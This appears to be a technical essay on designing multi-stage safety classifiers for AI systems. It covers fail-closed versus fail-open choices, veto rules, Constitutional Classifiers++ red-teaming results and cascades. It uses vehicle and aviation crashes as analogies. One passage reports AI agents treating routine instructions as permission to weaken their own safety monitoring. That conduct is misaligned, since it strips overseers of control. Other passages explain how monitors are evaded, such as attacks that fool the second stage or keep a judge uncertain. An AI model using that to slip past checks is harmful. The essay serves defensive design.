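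The car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as one. It labeled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. The software made these errors even though the car reported no sensor or system failures during the trip.

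At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software detected an emergency. It then began what Uber called action suppression, a one-second pause during which it would not brake for the hazard. Uber had added the pause because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. During the pause, the software was supposed to verify the hazard or the human operator was supposed to take over. But the operator was looking down and the car didn't alert her when the pause began, so she didn't take over and the car continued without braking during the pause.

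When the pause ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, a second rule allowed the car to brake hard only if that would avoid the collision completely, which was no longer possible. The software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The pause alone probably did not decide the outcome, because when it began, avoiding the crash already required harder braking than the software permitted. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking immediately, within the software's limits, would have cut the impact speed to between 30 and 35 mph. The second rule would have prevented that braking too, because it ruled out braking hard when doing so could only make a crash less severe.

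The Volvo's own automatic braking might have saved her. It could brake independently, but Uber's system switched it off while driving the car. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements and found that its braking would have avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Uber and Volvo had technical reasons for not running both systems at once. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to resolve conflicting commands.

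The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's distraction by her phone, and that she would likely have had time to react if she had been watching the road. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, including its failure to guard against inattentive operators, along with the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight. After the crash, Uber allowed its software to brake hard to soften a collision and kept Volvo's braking available.

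### The stall warning on Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot had disconnected. The aircraft had also lost the automatic protection that normally prevents a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. One of the copilots held the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and stalled.

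Flight 447's stall warning sounded at 2:10:51 a.m. It depended on sensors that measure the angle of the airflow, which need enough air moving past them to give a reliable reading. If all the measured airspeeds fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle readings as invalid and silenced the warning. This rule was partly meant to prevent false warnings, and it makes sense for an aircraft moving slowly along a runway. But Flight 447 was falling so steeply, with its nose up, that its measured airspeeds also dropped below 60 knots. The warning stopped about 50 seconds after it started, although the aircraft was still stalled.

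The rule treated a stall that couldn't be measured as no stall, and it was most likely to silence the warning when the stall was severe. A pilot who then correctly lowered the nose could bring the airspeed back above 60 knots and set the warning off again, which made the right action seem to cause the problem.

The silence can't explain why the crew failed to recover during the 50 seconds when the warning sounded. Flight Safety Foundation reports that they recognized the loss of reliable airspeed data but didn't carry out the checklist for it, and that coordination between them broke down. They either thought the stall warnings were false or mistook the aircraft's shaking for a sign of flying too fast. The silence may have mattered more to the captain, who had been resting and returned to the cockpit at 2:11:42, seconds before the warning stopped and with less than three minutes of flight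 left. According to Flying magazine's summary of the final report by BEA, the French accident investigator, the causes lay mostly in training and in what pilots expected, but BEA also recommended reviewing how the stall warning works at very low speeds.

### The case against failing closed

If the component that applies *Countermind*'s policies stops working, a fail-safe version rejects every request. An attacker could therefore disrupt the service for everyone else by deliberately overloading that component.

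Failing closed can also make a system less safe over time. Ye warns that operators who see too many spurious trips lose trust in a safety system and may bypass it, sometimes permanently. Each needless shutdown requires a restart, which gives people another chance to make a mistake. The crew of Flight 447 may have ignored a real warning because they thought it was false. Users who keep hitting needless blocks will look for a way to turn them off.

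The size of an outage depends on where the broken stage sits. If a second stage reviews only flagged exchanges, its failure can't stop the whole service. In the running example, if B goes down and the system lets A's flags stand, it blocks about 1% of traffic and the other 99% continues as usual. The operator still has to repair B quickly, because the blocked traffic includes 9,999 harmless exchanges per million.

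Failing closed is harder to justify for a first stage. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a filter that stops developers from sending confidential data to AI coding tools. It blocks a prompt if its classifier takes longer than ten seconds, returns an error or gives an answer that the program doesn't recognize. The paper's reason is that a leak is irreversible, while a false alarm only inconveniences the developer. But the filter screens every prompt, and most prompts it fails to check have not been flagged earlier. At the running example's prevalence of 1 in 10,000, blocking an unchecked exchange is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 9,999 times as bad as a false alarm. For an exchange that A has already flagged, the figure is 105. Confidential data probably turns up in developers' prompts far more often than 1 time in 10,000, which would make *PolicyGuard*'s choice easier to defend.

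An attacker can do harm by overloading B under either setting, but gains more if the system fails open. If the system fails closed, the overload disrupts the 1% of exchanges that A flags. If it fails open, the overload removes the block on harmful requests. The operator can limit the disruption by capping how much of B's capacity each account may use, though an attacker with many accounts could still cause some.

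For robots and vehicles, blocking every action may itself be dangerous. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) proposes a safety check for robots controlled by language models that fails closed for ordinary actions. If the check crashes or the robot's information is out of date, the robot can't continue its task. A few emergency actions, such as stopping, releasing a dangerous grip or asking a person for help, are approved in advance, each under its own narrow conditions. The paper also warns against letting the robot fall back on the model's original command when the check crashes.

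An operator can show "we couldn't check this request" separately from "this request looks harmful", and offer a retry, so that people don't learn to ignore real warnings. Making B more reliable helps most. If B fails on 1% of flags, failing closed raises the number of harmless exchanges blocked from 500 to 595 per million. If B fails on 10%, the number rises to about 1,450.

Some services should still fail open. If a filter looks for mildly rude language, a miss may be no worse than five or ten false alarms. In the running example, a miss would have to be as bad as 105 false alarms to justify keeping an unreviewed flag.

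## Arrangements that limit what a later stage can cancel

Under a hard veto, the second stage, B, can cancel any flag from the first stage, A, however strong the flag is and however weak B's evidence is. An operator can narrow this power and still remove most of the false alarms. The operator might require a very low score from B or the agreement of another judge to cancel a strong flag, or might prevent B from cancelling flags for the worst kinds of harm.

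### Seven designs on the same traffic

The table compares seven designs on the million exchanges, with the usual error rates for A and B and independent errors. Some of the designs depend on details that the running example has left open, so we also assume that:

- half of A's correct flags and 5% of its false ones are "strong", meaning that A's score is far above its threshold
- B gives a "strong" clearance to 2% of harmful exchanges and 60% of harmless ones
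- a third stage, C, has the same error rates as B
- a severe category contains 20 of the 100 harms and 1,000 of A's false flags.

| Design | Harms missed out of 100 | Harmless exchanges blocked | Reviews by later stages | Harms missed if B is down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard veto | 14.5 | 500 | 10,094 | 100 |
| Any-may-flag (OR) | 0.5 | 59,494 | 989,906 | 5 |
| Weighted scores: only a strong clearance cancels a strong flag | 10.7 | 675 | 10,094 | 52.5 |
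| Uncertain band: strong flags are final, B decides the rest | 9.75 | 975 | 9,547 | 52.5 |
| Two clearances: B and C must both clear | 5.95 | 975 | 19,603 | 14.5 |
| No veto in the severe category | 12.6 | 1,450 | 9,075 | 81 |
| Hold first, release after review | 14.5 | 500, and 9,499 delayed | 10,094 | 5 |

The figures in the last column apply when the system treats a missing response from B as a clearance, except in the holding design, where a held exchange stays held until someone releases it. If the system instead lets A's flags stand during the outage, every design misses 5 harms and blocks 9,999 harmless exchanges.

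Every design that misses fewer harms than the hard veto also blocks more harmless exchanges. For each extra harm caught, weighted scores add about 46 false blocks, two clearances add 56, the uncertain band adds 100 and OR adds about 4,200. An operator who considers a miss 500 times as bad as a false alarm should prefer any of the first three to the hard veto, but should still reject OR. Protecting the severe category adds 500 false blocks per extra harm caught, but that figure counts all harms equally, while the design is based on treating severe harms as worse than others.

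These figures depend on the assumptions. If C repeats all of B's verdicts, requiring two clearances gives the same result as a hard veto but takes almost twice as much reviewing.

Holding an exchange protects against outages and gives the reviewer time to look for more evidence, but it delays 9,499 harmless exchanges. It doesn't improve B's judgment, since a release is just a clearance that comes later.

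### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic moved from a hard veto to weighted scores in Constitutional Classifiers++, and Cunningham and colleagues describe both versions in their January 2026 paper. In the earlier cascade, a small language model screened all traffic and a larger one made the final decision on whatever it flagged. The production version replaced the small model with a probe, whose score also counts toward the final decision. The name "Constitutional Classifiers++" can refer to either version, because the conference abstract presents the earlier cascade as the production-grade system.

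| | Earlier cascade | Production version |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | Second classifier alone | 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier |
| Traffic sent to the second stage | about 10% | about 5.5% |
| Traffic refused | 0.036% | 0.050% |
| Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | 27.8 | 3.5 |
| Serious vulnerabilities found | 5 in 569,000 queries | 1 in 198,000 queries |
| Guarded model | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

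The scores are logits, which are logarithms of odds. A score of 0 means that harm and no harm look equally likely, and a higher score means that harm looks more likely. The paper doesn't give the blocking threshold, so suppose that the system blocks when the combined score is above 0. The classifier then cancels the probe's flag only if

classifier score < −(0.55 / 0.45) × probe score.

The classifier score must fall below about −2.4 to overrule a probe score of 2, and below about −4.9 to overrule a probe score of 4. If the scores are well calibrated, a classifier must put the chance of harm below 8% to overrule a probe that puts it at 88%, and below 0.8% to overrule one that puts it at 98%. In the earlier cascade, a classifier score just under the threshold was enough to cancel any flag.

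A higher threshold would let the classifier cancel more. With a threshold of 1, the two limits would be about −0.2 and −2.7.

The rule also covers weak flags. The probe can escalate an exchange even when its score, −1 for example, means the exchange is probably harmless. The system then blocks the exchange only if the classifier scores it above 1.2. Most escalations are probably weak flags, because fewer than 1 in 100 ends in a refusal.

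In a weighted sum, the classifier can cancel any flag, since a low enough classifier score can outweigh any probe score. An operator can limit this by setting a minimum for the classifier's score. If the system treated everything below −5 as −5, the classifier could never cancel a probe score above about 4.1.

The sum also needs a rule for a missing score. If the program enters 0 when the classifier fails, the probe's score alone determines the result. If it enters a very low number, that failure can cancel even the probe's strongest flag. Cunningham's team found during development and red-teaming that infrastructure bugs can work as jailbreaks.

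### Where the savings came from

The combined score contributed almost nothing to the reduction in compute, since a hard veto behind the same probe would have used just as little. In the earlier cascade, the first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and screened everything, while the second screened about 10% of traffic. The total was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the second stage on everything. The probe uses almost no compute, so the production version needs only about 0.055. The ratio is 7.9, which matches the roughly eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.

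Refusals rose from 0.036% to 0.050% of traffic. Anthropic's announcement describes the 0.050% rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38% that the first published system refused. In the paper's comparison, a newer implementation of that first design refused 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third.

The best evidence for combining scores comes from an offline test on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get past Anthropic's safeguards. The team hadn't trained any of the classifiers on exchanges from those people, and it set every system to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, so none could look better just by refusing more. The probe and the classifier together let through far fewer attacks than either alone. Combining two external classifiers, which read the text instead of the model's activations, helped much less.

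The team's explanation is that the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. On these attacks, their scores had a lower rank correlation than those of the two external classifiers. A hard veto would cancel the detections that only the probe made, but a weighted score can keep many of them. The correlation covers only attacks, so it doesn't show how many false alarms the combination removes.

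### Five vulnerabilities against one

In the red-teaming, a serious vulnerability was an attack that got answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Red-teamers found 0.0088 serious vulnerabilities per thousand queries in the earlier cascade and 0.0051 in the production version. Cunningham and colleagues call the production version's results the strongest of any system they evaluated.

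The counts are too small to show that the production version is safer. Suppose both systems had the same true rate. The production version received 26% of the 767,000 queries, so each of the six vulnerabilities had a 26% chance of turning up there. The chance that it would have at most one of the six is

0.74⁶ + 6 × 0.26 × 0.74⁵ ≈ 51%.

A result at least this favorable would therefore happen about half the time if the new design made no difference. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about one-eightieth to five, so the production version could be far safer or several times worse. If the observed rates were exactly right, a test would need between 7 and 8 million queries per system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

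Even this calculation is generous, because it treats queries as independent attempts, when one persistent person can send thousands of similar ones. The time it takes to find a vulnerability may be a better measure of effort. The only vulnerability found in the production version took 30 hours to find, and those in the earlier cascade took 33 hours on average.

Besides the decision rule, the two systems differed in the models they guarded and in their first stages. The production version also refused about 40% more traffic, which would probably stop some attacks under any rule. When comparing two other versions, Cunningham's team argued that the guarded model matters little because the classifiers determine most of a system's robustness. That may be right, but the effect of the new rule still can't be separated from the effects of the new probe and the extra refusals.

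No participant found a universal jailbreak for either system, where "universal" means that it worked on all eight questions. Experts outside the bounty program did find universal jailbreaks for the earlier cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. One group's failure to find such an attack therefore doesn't show that other testers couldn't find one.

### Why a combined score can beat AND and OR

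There is a mathematical reason to expect combined scores to do well. On a graph with A's score on one axis and B's on the other, each decision rule blocks a region. AND blocks the upper-right corner, where both scores are above their thresholds. OR blocks everything except the lower-left corner. A weighted sum blocks everything on one side of a slanted line.

The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 which region is best. For each pair of scores *x* and *y*, calculate the likelihood ratio

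Λ(*x*, *y*) = probability of (*x*, *y*) for a harmful exchange / probability of (*x*, *y*) for a harmless one,

and block the exchange if Λ is above a cutoff. According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other rule with the same false-alarm rate, or a lower one, catches more harm.

The proof ranks pairs of scores by Λ, which is the share of harmful exchanges that blocking a pair would catch, divided by the share of harmless exchanges it would block. The operator catches the most harm by blocking the pairs with the highest Λ first and continuing down the ranking until reaching the limit on false alarms. Any other rule must leave out some pairs with a higher Λ and block pairs with a lower one instead.

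The lemma covers AND and OR, so neither can beat the likelihood-ratio rule, but they can equal it if the stages report only verdicts. In the running example, Λ is 1,710 when both stages flag, 10 when only A does, 0.91 when only B does and 0.005 when neither does. Lowering the cutoff on Λ gives AND, then A alone, then OR. Any further gain has to come from the scores, which distinguish a strong flag from a weak one.

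If the two stages' scores are independent among harmful exchanges and among harmless ones, Λ is the product of their separate likelihood ratios, and its logarithm is a sum:

log Λ(*x*, *y*) = log Λ_A(*x*) + log Λ_B(*y*).

A well-calibrated logit equals the log likelihood ratio plus a constant, so adding calibrated logits with equal weights is the best possible rule. Anthropic's weights of 0.55 and 0.45 are nearly equal, and in the offline test equal weights did almost as well as the best weights.

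A simple model shows roughly how large the gain can be. Suppose the stages are independent and each stage's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 for harmless exchanges and on 3 for harmful ones. The operator sets each rule to allow 500 false flags per million exchanges, with equal thresholds for A and B under AND and OR.

| Rule | Harm caught | Harm caught if an attack fools B |
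|---|---|---|
| A alone | 39% | 39% |
| OR | 53% | 32% |
| AND | 70% | 2% |
| Sum of the scores | 83% | 12% |

On the traffic it was designed for, the sum misses 17 of 100 harms and AND misses 30.

### When the joint distribution changes

The lemma requires the operator to know how often each pair of scores occurs among harmful and harmless exchanges. In the last column of the table, that knowledge is out of date because an attacker has found a disguise that makes B score harmful exchanges exactly like harmless ones, while A's scores stay the same. The share of harmful exchanges that the sum catches drops from 83% to 12%, and OR, which was much worse before, now catches more than twice as many as the sum. If the disguise pushed B's scores far below those of ordinary harmless traffic, the sum would catch almost nothing, while OR would still catch about 32%.

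A wrong assumption about harmless traffic does less lasting damage. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.5 in both harmful and harmless traffic, but the operator set the threshold for independent scores, the sum raises about 3,600 false flags per million instead of 500. The operator would soon notice and could raise the threshold, though the sum would then catch only 57% of harm. Harmless traffic is plentiful enough to measure this correlation accurately, but data on harmful exchanges comes mostly from red-teamers, whose attacks may differ from those of real attackers.

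Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, compared replacing the first score with averaging. A probe scored each query for whether it was high-stakes, and the system could then consult a language model, the "expert". The final score was either the expert's score or the average of the two. The team defined the value of consulting the expert as

*v* = the expert's probability for the correct answer − the probe's probability for the correct answer.

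Replacing the probe's score with the expert's changes the probability of the correct answer by *v*, and averaging the two changes it by *v* / 2. Averaging therefore halves both the damage when the expert is wrong and the gain when it is right. The experiments followed this pattern. When the expert was weaker than the probe, averaging prevented most of the damage but also reduced the benefit of correcting the probe's mistakes.

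Averaging probabilities gives less protection than it seems to when the later stage is very confident. In one of the team's examples, the probe correctly gave a routine radiology note a score of 0.05, but a strong expert gave it almost 1.00. The average is 0.53, so a threshold of 0.5 would still wrongly flag the note. B can also cancel almost any flag, because if it gives a probability of 0, the average is below 0.5 unless A's score is 1. If weights of 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B were applied to probabilities instead of logits, B could never cancel a flag to which A gave more than 0.91.

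Pona and colleagues also limited the expert's influence by training another small probe to predict *v* and consulting the expert only when the prediction was high enough. The weak expert was worse than the original probe on average in all four of the study's collections, but in each one the new probe identified a group of cases where replacing the score helped. The system was allowed to consult the weak expert on 80% of inputs but used it on only about 35%. Accuracy rose by up to 6.6 percentage points over an earlier method, but the collections contained equal numbers of high-stakes and other queries, so the gains wouldn't carry over directly to rare harms.

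### A second opinion only for uncertain cases

The Gemini cascade described earlier treats the probe's most confident classifications as final and sends only cases in the uncertain band to a language model. Kramár and colleagues found that widening this band helped up to a point. Beyond that, letting the language model decide more cases raised the weighted error, though the error bars were wide.

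The results for the separate detectors suggest why some of the probe's flags should be final. On attacks modified with known jailbreaks, the selected probe missed 2.41% and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.74%. On attacks that a model had rewritten as stories, the probe missed twice as many as Flash. Letting Flash veto every flag would let through some of the known jailbreaks that only the probe catches, while never consulting Flash would let through many of the attacks rewritten as stories.

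The band can also make things worse. Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *CTO*, built a small language model for security work with two modes. The fast mode gives a probability without writing any text, and the slow mode writes out its verdict. In a cascade, the slow mode handles only cases where the fast mode is unsure. Mayoral-Vilches tested all three arrangements on 300 harmful and 210 harmless requests from WildJailbreak, a public collection of disguised requests.

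| | Harmful requests caught (of 300) | Harmless requests flagged (of 210) | Requests sent to the slow mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast mode alone | 264 (88.0%) | 13 (6.2%) | 0 |
| Slow mode alone | 289 (96.3%) | 30 (14.3%) | 510 |
| Cascade | 279 (93.0%) | 32 (15.2%) | 129 |

The cascade sent only a quarter of the requests to the slow mode, but it caught fewer harmful requests than the slow mode alone and flagged slightly more harmless ones.

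The position of the band was probably part of the problem. Scores from 0.3 to 0.7 went to the slow mode, but outside the band the cascade counted any score above 0.2 as a flag. A score of 0.25 was therefore a final flag, while the slow mode could still clear a request that scored 0.6, a stronger sign of harm. The paper's false-alarm rates for the fast mode at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.3 imply that about 20 harmless requests scored between the two, which would account for most of the cascade's 32 false alarms. The lower edge of the band has to match the flag threshold so that the slow mode also reviews the weakest flags.

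Mayoral-Vilches gives a formula for the savings. If the cascade sends a share *p* of cases to the slow mode, then

cost of the cascade / cost of the slow mode alone = *p* + cost of the fast mode / cost of the slow mode.

The cascade saves money whenever this is below 1, but the formula doesn't include accuracy. Across the paper's tests, combining the modes improved accuracy mainly when they were about equally good and made different mistakes. In a test of reviewing code for security flaws, the fast mode scored 84.1%, the slow mode 88.8% and the cascade 90.2%, with 36% of cases going to the slow mode. These scores average the accuracy on flawed and sound code.

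The largest loss came in a test of whether a model had refused a request. The fast mode was right 96.5% of the time, but the cascade only 82.3%. The slow mode was much worse at this task, so sending it the uncertain cases often replaced correct answers with wrong ones. An operator can't assume that a slower stage is more accurate just because it costs more to run or explains its answers.

Some uncertain verdicts lean one way, and the direction matters for agents that take actions. In the paper's test on records of agents' behavior, the cascade caught 103 of 125 risky records but also flagged 35 of 111 safe ones. The slow mode alone caught 91 risky records and flagged 20 safe ones. Mayoral-Vilches considers the cascade's performance suitable for requesting a review but not for interrupting an agent at work.

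### Two stages must agree to clear

Another way to limit a veto is to require a second clearance. In the stricter version of the water-network system in *HydroJEV*, a fast model and a set of hand-written rules must both clear a case. If the fast model fails to answer, the case always goes to review.

Across eight test sets, requiring agreement reduced the share of cases closed without review from 45% to 29%. The share of these closures that named the right cause rose from 75% to 83%. Most importantly, the number of physical faults closed as benign fell from 8.4 to 1.9 per test set. The reviewer had more cases to handle, but the stricter version still closed 35% to 38% of cases without review in the final tests on this network.

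Agreement between the two judges gave much less protection against unfamiliar attacks. The judges closed 76 of 200 cases of kinds that the designers hadn't used in development, and 31 of those 76 were really attacks or pump failures. The attacks imitated routine operation closely enough to get past both judges.

The study's main score didn't reflect this loss. With one language model as the reviewer, the early closures raised the score slightly, so the design passed its test. But the number of attacks that received any warning fell from 20 to 15 out of 50, and with another reviewer it fell from 30 to 23. The main score averages performance over four causes and depends on naming each one correctly, so an attack that the reviewer would have mistaken for a physical fault counted as an error even without early closure. An operator would much prefer that error to a closed case, because someone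 would still investigate.

*HydroJEV* suggests tightening the rule by also requiring the fast model to give a low probability of attack. That would combine agreement with a limit on scores. The paper also recommends keeping physical safety devices that act regardless of the software's output.

### Severe categories and the monitored system

The operator may decide that no later stage should be able to cancel flags for certain harms. In the running example, canceling is no longer justified when a miss is more than about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. A category of harm above that ratio needs its own rule, even if letting a later stage cancel flags is worthwhile for everything else.

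Such a rule works only if A or a fixed rule, rather than B, assigns the category. If B could relabel a weapons question as ordinary chemistry, the restriction would no longer apply and B could cancel the flag.

A also has to detect harm, not just a sensitive topic. OpenAI's 2025 safeguards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, as Cunningham and colleagues describe them, started with a fast classifier that identified whether content was about a topic such as biology, and ran a check that used more compute only when needed. If that classifier's flags were final, they would block nearly every biology student. A later stage therefore has to be able to cancel a topic filter's flags, and the operator needs a separate detector for flags that can't be canceled.

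The large developers' published designs differ in how far a later stage can cancel a strong probe result. Anthropic's production version makes a strong probe score harder for the classifier to override, while Google's experimental cascade makes strong probe flags final. Google says its findings informed the probes it has deployed to guard Gemini, but the paper doesn't say whether the deployed system includes the language-model stage. These descriptions date from 2025 and January 2026. Both companies and OpenAI have released newer models since then, and their safeguards may have changed.

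In systems that supervise agents, the monitored model can end up approving its own actions. *FinHarness* (2026) describes a safety system for AI agents that handle financial tasks. A language model judges selected actions as "safe", "uncertain" or "unsafe". The system blocks an unsafe action, but if the verdict is "uncertain", it only shows the agent the evidence. The agent can then drop the action, change its plan, ask a person or carry on. An attacker who controls the agent can therefore get an action through by keeping the judge uncertain.

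Holding the action until someone else decides would close this gap. ABC News reported that in October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. This is a good reason not to give a monitored system any power to clear actions. The agent can still supply evidence, such as the user's message authorizing a payment, but another stage should check that the message exists and covers the action before releasing the action.
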